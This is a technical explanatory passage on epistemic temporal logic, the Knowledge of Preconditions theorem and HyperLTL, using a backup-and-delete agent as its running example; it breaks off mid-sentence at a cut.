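# Specifying when an agent may act by what it knows: epistemic temporal logic, knowledge-based programs and their checking

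## What it means for an agent to know that an action is safe

Epistemic temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing what an agent knows and how its knowledge changes over time. It combines two older tools, temporal logic and epistemic logic. Engineers use temporal logic to write requirements such as "the valve never opens while the pump runs", while epistemic logic studies statements such as "Alice knows that it is raining". Computer scientists use the combination to analyse communication protocols, determine whether a monitor can detect a hidden fault, and write rules that let an agent act only when it has enough information. In this literature, an agent is anything that receives information and uses it to choose actions, such as a person, a robot, a program or a single processor in a network.

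Suppose a software agent manages a company's storage and may delete a data volume only if it knows that a backup of the volume exists. At time 0, a backup job either succeeds or fails; b means that a backup exists. At time 1, the backup service sends the message "done" if the job succeeded and nothing if it failed, but the network sometimes loses messages. At time 2, the agent deletes the volume, waits, or asks an operator. The agent's screen shows the message only at time 1, so at time 2 it is blank whatever happened before. Three histories are possible before the agent acts: the job succeeds and the message arrives, the job succeeds and the message is lost, or the job fails and no message is sent.

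| History | Backup job | Screen at time 1 | Screen at time 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| delivered | succeeds | "done" | blank |
| lost | succeeds | blank | blank |
| failed | fails | blank | blank |

An agent that remembers everything it has seen can pick out the delivered history from time 1 onwards, but it cannot tell the lost history from the failed one. A deletion would do no harm in the lost history but would destroy the only copy of the data in the failed one.

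Suppose the agent deletes the volume in the lost history, where the backup succeeded but the agent could not rule out that it had failed. Nothing in the log looks wrong, because it contains a successful backup and, two steps later, a deletion. A reader of the log can see the agent's uncertainty only by considering a history that did not occur, in which the backup failed and the agent observed the same things.

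### Runs, points and local states

The standard way to make this precise comes from the study of distributed systems, networks of processors that each see only part of what goes on. Designers of protocols for these networks routinely argued that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows the packet has arrived and can discard its copy, but their formal proofs left out the word "knows". *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990; conference version 1984) gave the word a definition. It used the idea from Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* that an agent knows whatever holds in every world it cannot rule out, and took the worlds to be moments in possible executions of the network. Halpern and Moses credit Cynthia Dwork and Stan Rosenschein with independently suggesting definitions of this kind to them. Rosenschein was working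 in artificial intelligence, where *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) defined a machine's knowledge by the correlation between its state and the state of its environment, so that a machine can know a fact without storing any sentence that expresses it. The definitions below follow *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), the textbook of the field, which Halpern and Moses wrote with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi.

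A global state describes everything relevant at one moment. It consists of a local state for each agent and an environment state, which covers whatever the local states leave out. In the example, the environment state records whether the backup exists and whether the network dropped the message. A run r assigns a global state r(m) to each time m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so a run is one complete possible history of the system, including facts the agent cannot see. A point (r, m) is a run together with a time.

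A system is a nonempty set of runs. An interpreted system adds a labelling that specifies which atomic facts hold at each point. The atomic facts include b and *delete*, and *delete* holds at exactly the points where the agent deletes the volume. A run's trace is the sequence of atomic facts along it. A run also includes the agent's choice at time 2. If the agent always makes the same choice after the same observations, the system has one run for each of the table's three rows.

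Most of the modelling judgement goes into the local state. As a rule of thumb, Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, recommends putting into it the information that the agent may use when it decides what to do. The default here is synchronous perfect recall: the agent remembers all its observations and can count the steps. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, builds this in by comparing histories observation by observation, with a blank observation still counting as a step. At time 2 in the delivered run the agent's local state is therefore the sequence blank, "done", blank. In the lost and failed runs it is blank, blank, blank. (An agent that forgot the message would know less at time 2.)

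Now write r_a(m) for the local state of agent a at the point (r, m). The definition of knowledge is one line long:

> K_a φ holds at (r, m) if and only if φ holds at every point (r′, m′) of the system with r′_a(m′) = r_a(m).

The agent knows φ when φ holds at every point where the agent has the same local state as it has now. The system states at those points make up the agent's information set. The example has three runs and three times, so nine evaluations cover it.

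| K_a b holds? | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| delivered | no | yes | yes |
| lost | no | no | no |
| failed | no | no | no |

At time 0 the agent has seen one blank screen in every run. One of those runs has no backup, so K_a b is false in all of them, even where the backup exists. At time 1 in the delivered run the agent has seen "done". No other run contains that local state, and b is true in this one, so K_a b is true. In the lost run b is also true at time 1, but the screen is still blank and the agent has the same local state as at (failed, 1), where b is false, so K_a b is false. The agent in the failed run does not know that the backup is missing either, because it cannot rule out being in the lost run.

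What the agent knows depends on the whole set of runs in the system. If the network never drops a message, the lost run is no longer in that set. The failed run has the same events as before, but a blank screen at time 1 now occurs only in runs without a backup, so the agent knows that the job failed. Moses gives a similar example in which Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and he receives it one step later. If messages can be lost or delayed, Alice does not know at time 2 that Bob has it. She does know if every message arrives in exactly one step, even though the run is the same in both systems.

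Adding runs can remove knowledge. Suppose the system has a fourth run in which a faulty backup service sends "done" after a failed job. K_a b is then false at every point, including those of the delivered run, because the agent can no longer tell from the message whether the job succeeded. Fagin and colleagues leave the choice of runs to the designer or analyst, and call finding a good representation of a system "far more of an art than a science".

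### The rule as a formula

The rule also has to cover time, since it constrains the agent at every step. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, supplies the operators for this. At a point (r, m):

- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at time m + 1 of the same run.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at all later times of the run.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later time of the run.
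- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every time from now until just before that.
- φ W ψ ("weak until") is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ: either φ holds until ψ does, or ψ never comes and φ holds forever.
- P φ ("once") holds if φ holds now or held at some earlier time of the run.

The 1995 textbook omits past operators such as P to save notation, but Bollig includes them. P is useful when an observation is no longer present. For example, at time 2 in the delivered run, "done" is no longer on the screen, but the agent knows that it was there once.

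KLTL is LTL with the knowledge operator added. Its formulas start from atomic facts p and grow by the grammar

> φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ | P φ | K_a φ

with the other operators as abbreviations. There is one large difference between the old operators and the new one. Whether a pure LTL formula holds at a point depends only on the run through that point, so an analyst can settle it from a single trace. K_a sends the analyst to other runs.

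In this language the agent's rule is

> G(delete → K_a b)

that is, at every point where the agent deletes the volume, it knows that a backup exists. An agent that deletes only after it has seen "done" satisfies the formula in all three runs. An agent that always deletes at time 2 violates it in the failed run, where it destroys the data, and also in the lost run, where the data survive by luck.

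An agent that never deletes anything also satisfies the rule, because the formula restricts deletion but doesn't require the agent to find out whether a backup exists. Someone who also wants the agent to be useful might add b → F K_a b, evaluated at time 0, which means that if the backup succeeds, the agent eventually knows it. This formula is false in the lost run. The agent would have more chances to learn of the backup if the service repeated its message until it received an acknowledgement, as the sender does in the textbook's standard example of a faulty line. Even then, the formula would not be true in every run, because the line might lose every copy of the message.

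We could also write the rule as ¬delete W K_a b, which forbids deletion until the agent knows that a backup exists. The weak operator is right here because a strong until would also require the agent to come to know b at some point, which never happens in the lost run. In the example the two versions agree, because K_a b stays true once "done" has arrived. They differ if the backup might expire between time 1 and time 2 without the agent noticing. The weak-until version then still allows a deletion at time 2 based on what the agent knew at time 1, while the version with G forbids it. The version with G is usually preferable for irreversible actions.

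Knowledge operators can nest because K_a φ is itself a formula. Treat the backup service as a second agent s that remembers what it has sent and receives no reply. At time 1 in the delivered run, K_a b is true, which is all the deletion rule requires. But K_s K_a b is false, because the service sent the same message in the lost run and cannot tell the two runs apart. If the agent sent an acknowledgement and it arrived, the service would know that K_a b holds, but the agent would not know whether the acknowledgement had arrived. Halpern and Moses proved that two parties cannot reach common knowledge of a new fact by exchanging messages on an unreliable channel. Common knowledge is the state in which both know the fact, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

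### What the definition guarantees

Having the same local state is an equivalence relation between points, since it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Halpern and Moses point out that this alone gives K_a the properties known as S5.

- What the agent knows is true: K_a φ → φ. The present point is itself one of the points with the present local state, so φ has to hold there.
- The agent knows what it knows: K_a φ → K_a K_a φ. At every point with the same local state the definition checks the same set of points and returns the same answer.
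- The agent knows what it does not know: ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ. If the check fails at one of these points, it fails at all of them.
- The agent knows the consequences of what it knows: if K_a φ and K_a(φ → ψ), then K_a ψ. Wherever φ and φ → ψ both hold, ψ holds.
- The agent knows whatever holds at every point of the system, because the points it cannot rule out are among them.

In the lost and failed runs, the agent does not know b, and by the third property it knows that it does not. It can therefore follow the instruction "ask the operator if you do not know that a backup exists" using only information it has.

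The first property, that whatever an agent knows is true, separates knowledge from belief. Fagin and colleagues match each axiom to a feature of the relation between points, and this one corresponds to the requirement that an agent at any point consider that point possible. A logic of belief drops the requirement, so its agents can be wrong. S5 keeps it, but this guarantees that what an agent knows is true only in the runs the model contains. If the real backup service has a fault that appears in no run of the model, the agent can "know" b in the model while the real volume has no backup.

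Philosophers have long objected to S5 as an account of human knowledge. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, in *What Can Machines Know?*, a 1986 conference paper, list the two usual objections: people do not see every consequence of what they know, and they are often unaware of their own ignorance. They reply that neither objection applies to their notion of knowledge, which an outside analyst ascribes to an agent based on the information its state carries. That seems right, but, as Moses openly acknowledges, the definition ignores how hard it is to compute what is known. Suppose the service sent, instead of "done", a long cryptographic receipt that only a successful job can produce. By the definition, the agent knows b as soon as the receipt arrives, even if checking the receipt would take it a century.

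For someone writing a safety rule, the idealisation matters when K_a b is true, because the agent may have enough information to conclude that there is a backup and still fail to draw that conclusion. When K_a b is false, better reasoning does not help, because some run that fits everything the agent has seen contains no backup. Halpern and Moses favour the version of the definition with complete memory for impossibility proofs for this reason. If processors cannot perform an action with the knowledge that version gives them, in general they cannot perform it at all.

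## Deriving what an agent must know from a rule about what it may do

The rule G(delete → K_a b) mentions knowledge explicitly, but most specifications do not. A company's operating manual is more likely to require that the agent delete a volume only if a backup exists, which is the LTL formula G(delete → b). Moses proved that an agent whose local state determines its actions can satisfy this formula in every run only if, whenever it deletes a volume, it knows that a backup exists. He calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions principle.

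### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses two definitions. An action is conscious for agent a in a system if a's local state determines whether a performs it, so that at any two points where a has the same local state, a performs the action at both or at neither. An agent that follows a deterministic program and gets to move at every step performs only conscious actions. A fact ψ is a necessary condition for an action in a system if ψ holds at every point where the agent performs the action.

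> If *act* is a conscious action of agent a in a system, and ψ is a necessary condition for *act* in that system, then K_a ψ is also a necessary condition for *act* in that system.

The proof takes a few lines.

1. Take any point (r, m) at which a performs the action. We have to show that ψ holds at every point where a has the same local state as at (r, m).
2. Let (r′, m′) be any such point.
3. The action is conscious, so a performs it at (r′, m′) as well.
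4. ψ is a necessary condition for the action, so ψ holds at (r′, m′).
5. Nothing about (r′, m′) mattered except a's local state, so ψ holds at all such points. By definition, K_a ψ holds at (r, m).

The argument makes no assumption about how messages travel, how many agents there are or how much they remember.

Suppose the deletion agent runs a deterministic program, and its manual contains only the plain rule. If the program deletes the volume after three blank screens, it does so in the failed run as well as in the lost one, so the programmer has to rule out deletion in both. The program can then delete the volume only in the delivered run, from time 1 onwards, when the agent knows that the backup exists.

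Moses's example is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice, who has a large balance, asks for a modest sum while the machine is out of contact with the bank, and the machine refuses. The bank's rule concerns only her balance, but the machine must refuse because it would be in the same local state if her account were empty. If it paid her, it would also pay a customer without money in some other run. Under any safety rule, an agent with partial information must sometimes refuse to act when acting would have done no harm. The bank can reduce such refusals by giving the machine more information, for instance through a second line, but not by programming it more cleverly.

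It can be harder to see what an agent needs in order to know a precondition. Moses describes four agents in a row who hold the numbers 75, 100, 80 and 90. Agent 1 must print the largest number and nothing else. Agent 2 sends it the message that its own number is 100. Agent 1 now has the right answer, but it may not print it if the same message could have arrived while agent 3 held 150. What would be enough depends on the system:

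- If numbers travel from right to left, and each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received, the single message "100" is enough.
- If agent 1 cannot rule out a fifth agent further along, even all four numbers are not enough.
- If no number can exceed 100, agent 1 knows the maximum as soon as it sees a 100.
- Suppose all agents start together, each message takes one step, agents forward only numbers larger than any they have sent before, and agent 1 knows that nobody is more than three links away. Agent 1 then receives "100" at time 1 and knows that it is the maximum at time 3, when nothing more has come.

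The programs that solve these versions have little in common except that agent 1 prints a number only when it knows that the number is the maximum. It can also safely print as soon as it knows this, because whatever it knows is true.

In the last version, agent 1 learns from silence. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) uses the theorem to analyse what processes can learn in this way when some may crash. The silence of a single process then proves little, since it may have crashed before sending anything. But *Fire!* (Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid, 2021) explains that if at most f processes can crash, the silence of f + 1 processes that would all have sent the same warning is reliable, because at least one of them is still working.

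### Why the plain rule is often enough

To see one consequence of the theorem, let *safe* be any fact and *act* be a conscious action of agent a.

> G(act → safe) holds in every run of the system if and only if G(act → K_a safe) holds in every run of the system.

The left-to-right direction is the theorem. The right-to-left direction follows from K_a safe → safe, which holds for any action, conscious or not. Adding K_a to the rule therefore makes a deterministic agent no safer, and checking all its runs against the plain rule also checks them against the epistemic one.

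The words "every run" are essential because the two formulas can differ on a single run. If the agent always deletes at time 2, its lost run violates only the epistemic rule. But the failed run violates both, so neither formula holds in every run of the system.

The knowledge operator still makes a difference to several kinds of requirement.

- Someone may have to judge a single logged run, where only the epistemic formula separates a lucky guess from a deletion based on knowledge.
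- A rule may require the agent to act. Suppose the company wants old volumes gone and writes b → F delete, evaluated at time 0: if the backup succeeds, the agent eventually deletes the volume. No deterministic agent can satisfy both this and the safety rule, because it would have to delete in the lost run and refrain in the failed run on the same observations. The agent can satisfy F K_a b → F delete, which requires it to delete only if it comes to know that the backup exists.
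- A rule may require ignorance. If m means that the volume contains medical records, G(¬K_a m ∧ ¬K_a ¬m) forbids the agent ever to find out whether it does. The theorem is no help here because it derives only what an agent must know, never what it must not know.
- A rule may concern what somebody else knows. G(delete → K_o b) allows deletion only if the operator o knows that there is a backup. If we apply the theorem with K_o b as the necessary condition, we find that the agent must know that the operator knows: delete → K_a K_o b.

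### Actions that the local state does not determine

The theorem can fail if something outside the agent's local state helps determine whether the action happens. Suppose the agent sends a delete command at time 2 whatever it has seen. The storage service checks for a backup and removes the volume only if it finds one. Let *delete* stand for the removal. Then delete → b holds at every point of the system, but in the lost run the volume is removed although the agent does not know that a backup exists. The removal is not a conscious action of the agent, because it depends on b, which the agent cannot see. Sending the command is a conscious action, but b is not a necessary condition for it.

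This arrangement is safe and often sensible. If the storage service's local state determines whether it removes the volume, the theorem applies to the service, which must know b when it acts. A designer who doesn't want to give the agent more information can put the check in a component that already has it.

Random choice raises a different problem. Suppose the agent tosses a coin when it has seen only blank screens, and deletes the volume on heads. An analyst builds a system from a few recorded runs, in which heads came up only when there was a backup. Every run in this system satisfies the plain rule, although the agent was guessing. The system is faulty because it leaves out a run that could easily have occurred, in which the job failed and the coin came up heads.

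The lecture *Knowledge and Action in DA and BDA* (Moses, 2018) replaces conscious actions with a weaker notion that deals with this. An action is state-enabled if, whenever the agent performs it at some point and has the same local state at another point (r′, m′), the system contains a run that agrees with r′ up to time m′ and in which the agent performs the action at m′. For example, if the coin can come up heads in one run, it can come up heads in every run that looks the same to the agent. The analyst must then add the run in which the job fails and the coin comes up heads, and this run violates the plain rule.

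For state-enabled actions, the fact ψ must meet a condition too. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) describes a system with one agent and two runs that start in the same state. The agent chooses at random, performing one action in the first run and a different action in the second. Let ψ be the fact that the agent is performing the first action. This is trivially a necessary condition for that action, but the agent does not know it while the choice is still open. Requiring ψ to be what Zamir and Moses call past-based is enough to fix this. A fact is past-based if any two runs that agree up to a given time also agree on the fact at that time. The proof then needs one extra step. The agent performs the action at time m′ in the added run, so ψ holds there, and because that run agrees with r′ up to m′, ψ also holds at (r′, m′). The fact that a backup exists is past-based,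 but the fact that the operator will receive a notice that the volume is gone is not.

Moses also warns that the original theorem does not cover asynchronous systems, in which an agent that is ready to act may have to wait for its turn. The agent can then act at one point and wait at another while in the same local state. The weaker assumption also helps here, provided the agent could have had its turn at either point.

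The theorem applies only if the necessary condition holds without exception. Zamir and Moses give a protocol in which Bob fires in 99% of the cases where Alice does, yet Alice sometimes fires when she is certain that Bob will not. Rules that allow a small probability of failure need a probabilistic version of the theorem.

### Actions that depend on what other agents do

The theorem gives a stronger result when one agent's action is a precondition for another's. Suppose a billing agent c may close a customer's account only after agent a has deleted the customer's volume. By the theorem, c must know that a has deleted the volume, and a deletes it only when a knows that there is a backup. If backups are permanent and a remembers having deleted the volume, c can close the account only when K_c K_a b holds, meaning that c knows that a knows there is a backup.

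Moses proves this for sequences of any length. Let agents 1 to k perform conscious actions, and let each action happen only if the previous one has already happened or happens at the same time. Let ψ be a necessary condition for the first action that stays true once it is true, and let each agent remember its own action. Then agent j can act only when K_j K_{j−1} … K_1 ψ holds. The proof is by induction on j. Once agent j has acted, it remembers doing so, so it has acted at every point where it has the same local state. At all those points agent j − 1 has also acted, so K_{j−1} … K_1 ψ holds by the previous step. Agent j therefore knows K_{j−1} … K_1 ψ.

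Nested knowledge requires communication. Moses (2019) gives the example of a frozen bank account in the lecture *Knowledge and Distributed Coordination*. Charlie pays money in, Bob then reactivates the account, and Alice may cash Charlie's cheque only after that. When she does, she must know that Bob knows about the deposit. A theorem published by K. Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra in 1986 implies that this requires a chain of messages from Bob to Alice if messages can take arbitrarily long. Clocks and delivery deadlines can replace part of the chain. Suppose Charlie writes to Bob and Alice at time t, and his messages reach Bob within 10 steps. If Alice has heard from Charlie and knows that Bob reactivates the account on receiving the message, she can cash the cheque at time t + 10 without hearing from Bob.

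Agents that must act simultaneously need common knowledge of the precondition, not just individual knowledge. Suppose the company keeps two copies of the volume, agents a and c each delete one, and the rule requires them to do so at the same moment or not at all. As before, neither may delete unless b holds. By the theorem, K_a b is a necessary condition for a's deletion. Since c deletes only when a does, K_a b is also necessary for c's deletion. Applying the theorem to c then makes K_c K_a b necessary for c's deletion, and hence for a's. Applying it to a gives K_a K_c K_a b, and so on without end, which together mean that b must be common knowledge between them.

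If the two agents start out not knowing whether the backup succeeded, and can communicate only over a network that may lose messages, they cannot reach common knowledge of b, as Halpern and Moses showed. Adding the words "at the same moment" to the rule therefore prevents them from ever deleting anything.

Moses illustrates the general theorem with the firing squad problem. A group of agents must all fire at the same time, but only after at least one of them has received a "go" message. By the theorem, they cannot fire until it is common knowledge among them that a "go" has arrived. Common knowledge always arises for the whole group at the same time, so if each agent fires as soon as this is common knowledge, they fire together and as early as possible.

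### Designing protocols from their preconditions

Engineers can use the theorem to find out how early an agent may act. *Unbeatable Consensus* (Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses, 2014) applies it to a standard problem in distributed computing. Each of several processes starts with a 0 or a 1. They exchange messages in rounds, and up to f of them may crash. The processes that do not crash must all decide on the same value, and it must be one that some process started with.

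A simple solution is to wait until time f + 1. By then, either all the surviving processes know that somebody started with 0, and they can decide on 0, or none of them does, and they can decide on 1. Waiting is often unnecessary. A process may decide on 0 only if somebody started with 0, so by the theorem it must know this, and the designers let each process decide on 0 as soon as it does. A process may decide on 1 only if nobody decides on 0. Since processes decide on 0 as soon as they know of a 0, this means that no active process knows of one, and by the theorem the process must know that. In the resulting program, a process decides on 0 when it knows that somebody started with 0, and on 1 when it knows that no active process knows of a 0.

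Castañeda and colleagues also found ordinary tests equivalent to these knowledge tests. The second one checks whether a 0 could have travelled from process to process, one process per round, without the deciding process hearing of it. They proved that no other protocol always lets the processes decide at least as early as this one and sometimes earlier. *Unbeatable Set Consensus via Topological and Combinatorial Reasoning* (2016) uses the theorem for a variant in which the processes may settle on a small number of different values.

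### When agents cannot trust their own records

The theorem can also show that a rule is too strict. In some systems, faulty agents, called byzantine, may do anything, including lie and record events that never happened. Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, reports a proof that no agent in such a system, faulty or not, can know that a particular event took place, because for every point there is another at which the agent has the same local state but everything recorded in that state is false. Kuznets compares the agent at this second point to a brain in a vat. If the deletion agent might be byzantine, remembering the message "done" never gives it knowledge of b, so by the theorem the plain rule never allows it to delete.

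The standard remedy is to require b only when the agent that deletes is correct, meaning not faulty. The proof of the theorem still works if we restrict it to points where the agent is correct. The agent then has to satisfy K_a(correct_a → b), which means it knows that if it is correct, there is a backup. Kuznets calls this belief. A correct agent that deletes only when it has this belief never destroys the only copy. A faulty agent might still do so, and no rule about its knowledge could prevent it, because its actions no longer depend on its program.

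Coordinating such agents requires further changes. Fruzsa and colleagues study a relative of the firing squad problem in which all correct agents must eventually fire if one of them does, though not necessarily at the same time, and only if a correct agent has observed a start signal. The agents again need a form of common knowledge, but a weaker one that builds on the statement "if this agent is correct, it believes the signal occurred" and that they may reach at different times.

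The principle also holds for beliefs that may be false. *Unbelievably Complex* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) derives it as a rule of inference in a logic of such beliefs. If ψ follows from a statement about the agent's own state, such as "the agent is deleting the volume", then so does the agent's belief in ψ. The two safety rules are no longer equivalent, however. An agent that deletes only when there is a backup must still believe that there is one when it deletes, but an agent that deletes only when it believes there is a backup may delete without one.

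## Deciding whether the rule needs a knowledge operator, a hyperproperty or only a trace property

If an agent's local state determines whether it deletes, checking every run against the plain LTL rule G(delete → b) is enough. In other cases, such as judging a single log, whoever writes the epistemic rule G(delete → K_a b) has to choose between KLTL, which has the knowledge operator, and a logic that compares traces directly.

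### One trace, two verdicts

A trace property is a requirement that each trace meets or violates on its own. Formally, it is a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to the set. Every LTL formula defines a trace property.

If backup jobs can fail, the trace of the lost run with a deletion at time 2 violates the epistemic rule, because the failed run has the same blank screens. If jobs never fail, the system contains only delivered and lost runs, so a backup exists at every point. The agent always knows this, so the same trace satisfies the rule.

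If the agent always deletes at time 2, a trace property could still separate the two systems, because the failed run breaks the plain rule too. But suppose the storage service removes the volume only when it finds a backup, so that the failed run contains no deletion. A system with only the delivered and lost runs satisfies the epistemic rule. So does a system with only the failed run, because nothing is deleted there. A system with all three runs breaks it. No trace property can hold for two systems and fail for their combination, because a set that contains all the traces of both systems also contains all the traces of the combined system.

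The epistemic rule is therefore a hyperproperty, a requirement on a whole set of traces. According to Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term in 2008, although security researchers had studied particular cases for decades.

Even the full set of traces may not be enough to decide whether a knowledge rule holds. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, describe a hiring system in which an applicant gets an offer only by matching the recruiter's preferences. Their rule is that an applicant who gets no offer must know which attributes would have led to one. In one trace, the applicant applies for an IT job while the recruiter wants someone for sales. This trace satisfies the rule if applicants see the recruiter's preferences afterwards and violates it if they never do. Both versions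 of the system have the same traces and differ only in what the applicant observes.

Adding runs to the model can break the deletion rule, G(delete → K_a b), but removing runs cannot. With more runs, b may have to hold at more points for K_a b to be true, and its truth value at the old points does not change. New runs can therefore destroy the agent's knowledge of b but never create it. An analyst who is unsure whether a run is possible should include it in the model, because the extra run may make a compliant agent look like a violator but cannot hide a violation.

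By contrast, removing a possible run can break a rule that requires ignorance. Suppose the agent must never find out that a backup job has failed. While the network is unreliable, a blank screen could mean that the job failed or that the message reporting success was lost. Repairing the network only removes the run in which the message is lost, but the agent can then tell from a blank screen that the job failed, which breaks the rule.

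### Comparing traces in HyperLTL

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which adds quantifiers over traces to LTL. A formula begins with its quantifiers and continues with an LTL formula in which each atomic fact carries the name of a trace:

> φ ::= ∀π φ | ∃π φ | ψ
>
> ψ ::= p_π | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

∀π means "for every trace π of the system", ∃π means "for some trace π of the system", and b_π means that b holds now in trace π. The temporal operators advance all the named traces together, one step at a time. G, F and W are abbreviations, as in LTL.

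A standard example is observational determinism, which requires that any two traces with the same public input have the same public output:

> ∀π ∀π′ (in_π ↔ in_π′) → G(out_π ↔ out_π′)

A program that copies a secret into a public variable breaks this, because two traces with the same public input and different secrets have different outputs. Like the deletion rule, the formula has only universal quantifiers and still holds when traces are removed. Clarkson and Finkbeiner's group point out that this protects it against refinement attacks, in which an attacker exploits an implementation that has fewer behaviours than its specification allows.

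To translate the deletion rule, let *done* hold when the screen shows the message. This is the only fact the agent observes, so obs_π ≠ obs_π′ is short for done_π ↔ ¬done_π′. (With more observable facts, it would mean that the traces differ on at least one of them.) The rule becomes

> ∀π ∀π′ (delete_π → b_π′) W (obs_π ≠ obs_π′)

The formula means that, for any two traces, a deletion in the first requires a backup in the second as long as the agent's observations have been the same in both. The weak until covers pairs whose observations never differ. For other pairs, the requirement stops applying at the first step where the observations differ, which is right because the agent already has that step's observation when it acts. The requirement therefore applies at time m exactly when the observations agree from time 0 to time m. Under synchronous perfect recall, this means the agent has the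 same local state in both traces. Fixing π and letting π′ range over all traces gives the definition of K_a b.

For an agent that always deletes at time 2, there are nine ordered pairs to check.

| π | π′ | Observations first differ | (delete_π → b_π′) W (obs_π ≠ obs_π′) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| delivered | delivered | never | true |
| delivered | lost | time 1 | true |
| delivered | failed | time 1 | true |
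| lost | delivered | time 1 | true |
| lost | lost | never | true |
| lost | failed | never | **false** |
| failed | delivered | time 1 | true |
| failed | lost | never | true |
| failed | failed | never | **false** |

Pairing a trace with itself is the same as checking the plain rule, so the failed run breaks the rule when paired with itself. If the storage service removes the volume only when it finds a backup, the last row becomes true and only the pair of lost and failed breaks the rule. If the agent deletes only after seeing "done", all nine rows are true.

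Two traces are always enough to show a violation, one in which the agent deletes and another with the same observations up to that moment but no backup. What happens in either trace after the deletion doesn't matter. To show that the agent deleted without knowledge, an auditor therefore only has to show that one such alternative history was possible.

Each further knowledge operator adds a trace. Suppose that the agent may delete only if it knows that the operator o knows of the backup, G(delete → K_a K_o b). With superscripts for whose observations we compare, this becomes

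> ∀π ∀π′ ∀π″ (delete_π → b_π″) W (obs^a_π ≠ obs^a_π′ ∨ obs^o_π′ ≠ obs^o_π″)

A violation now involves three traces. The agent cannot tell the first from the second, the operator cannot tell the second from the third, and the third has no backup.

In these translations, the observable facts appear in the formula itself, so someone has to rewrite the HyperLTL rule if the company adds a second indicator to the agent's screen. The KLTL rule stays the same, because the model specifies what the agent observes.

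### Training agents on HyperLTL formulas

Since 2025, researchers have also used HyperLTL formulas as training objectives. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses them in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In one example, with a firefighting drone and a medical drone, the formula has the form ∀π ∃π′. It requires that for every path of the firefighting drone there is a path of the medical drone that reaches all the victims, stays within two cells of the firefighting drone and enters a burning zone only after the fire there is out.

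The method first replaces the existential trace with a function of the universal one, so that the medic's path becomes a response to the firefighter's. It then turns the formula into a score for how well a pair of paths satisfies it. A condition such as "distance < 3" receives the value 3 minus the distance, "and" takes the minimum of its parts, G takes the minimum over time and F the maximum. Finally, a standard learning algorithm learns one policy for each trace variable, with this score as the reward.

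The method makes agents more likely to satisfy the formula but does not guarantee that they will. Hsu and colleagues trained pairs of agents to reach their goals in grid worlds without colliding, and compared them with agents under a shield, a component that blocks unsafe moves. On a map called Pentagon, their agents needed about 12 steps on average and the shielded agents about 75. But their agents averaged 0.53 collisions per evaluation, while the shielded agents had none. The same algorithm with neither the shield nor the formula averaged 0.28. These averages varied widely between training runs. On two other maps, their agents had no collisions.

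*HypRL* assumes that the agents can observe the whole state, which would make a rule about knowledge pointless. *HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. During training, the method uses information about all the agents and trains a model to predict the other agents' paths from one agent's observations. After training, each agent acts on its own observations. On one of the hardest maps of a benchmark based on StarCraft II, the trained teams won about 60% of their battles, while the same algorithm with the benchmark's usual reward won less than 5%. Some of this improvement must come from the tactic in the formula, which encouraged the agents to hold a narrow passage and fight from there.

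Both methods are designed for coordination, where each trace variable stands for a different agent's behaviour. In the deletion rule, both variables range over possible runs of the same agent, so the two policies would have to be identical. *HyPOLE* also computes its reward from a most likely path for each observation history, whereas knowledge depends on every path consistent with that history.

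The plain rule is also likely to be the better training signal for this example. Suppose that one job in 100 fails, one message in 100 is lost, and the agent always deletes at time 2. About one randomly sampled pair of runs in 5,000 then breaks the HyperLTL formula, because the first run must have a blank screen and the second a failed job. One run in 100 breaks the plain rule. If the learned policy chooses a fixed action for each history of observations, the two rules are equivalent over all runs, so the trainer can use the plain one without weakening the requirement.

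Formulas with an existential trace are more promising because they have no plain counterpart. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) uses one to plan a robot's movements so that an observer cannot infer a secret. Whenever the robot enters a secret region, there must be an alternative trajectory that leads to a non-secret region. The planner computes both trajectories together, without learning.

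### What each logic can state that the other cannot

Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) proved in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* that neither HyperLTL nor KLTL can replace the other, even for systems with finitely many states. So although the deletion rule can be translated from KLTL into HyperLTL, some other KLTL formulas cannot.

Their KLTL formula, X F K_a ¬p, must hold in every run for an agent that observes nothing about p. Let p mean that a backup job is running, and suppose the agent sees nothing and can only count steps. The formula then means that there is a time after the start when no run has a backup job running, so the agent could safely restart the backup service at that time.

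HyperLTL has trouble expressing this because its quantifiers choose the traces before the temporal operators choose a time. The formula ∀π X F ¬p_π, for instance, allows p to be false at a different time in each run. Adding trace variables doesn't help, since a formula has a fixed number of them and the requirement concerns all runs at once. To prove that HyperLTL cannot express the requirement, Bozzelli and colleagues construct two systems for every n, each with n + 1 runs. In the first system, p holds in at least one run at every time after the start. The second system omits one occurrence of p, so there is a time at which p holds in no run. A HyperLTL formula of size less than n has too few trace variables to refer to all the runs at once. Because the occurrences of p form a self-similar pattern, the formula cannot distinguish the time without p from nearby times at which p holds only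 in a run it doesn't refer to. It therefore has the same truth value in both systems.

In the other direction, their example is the HyperLTL formula

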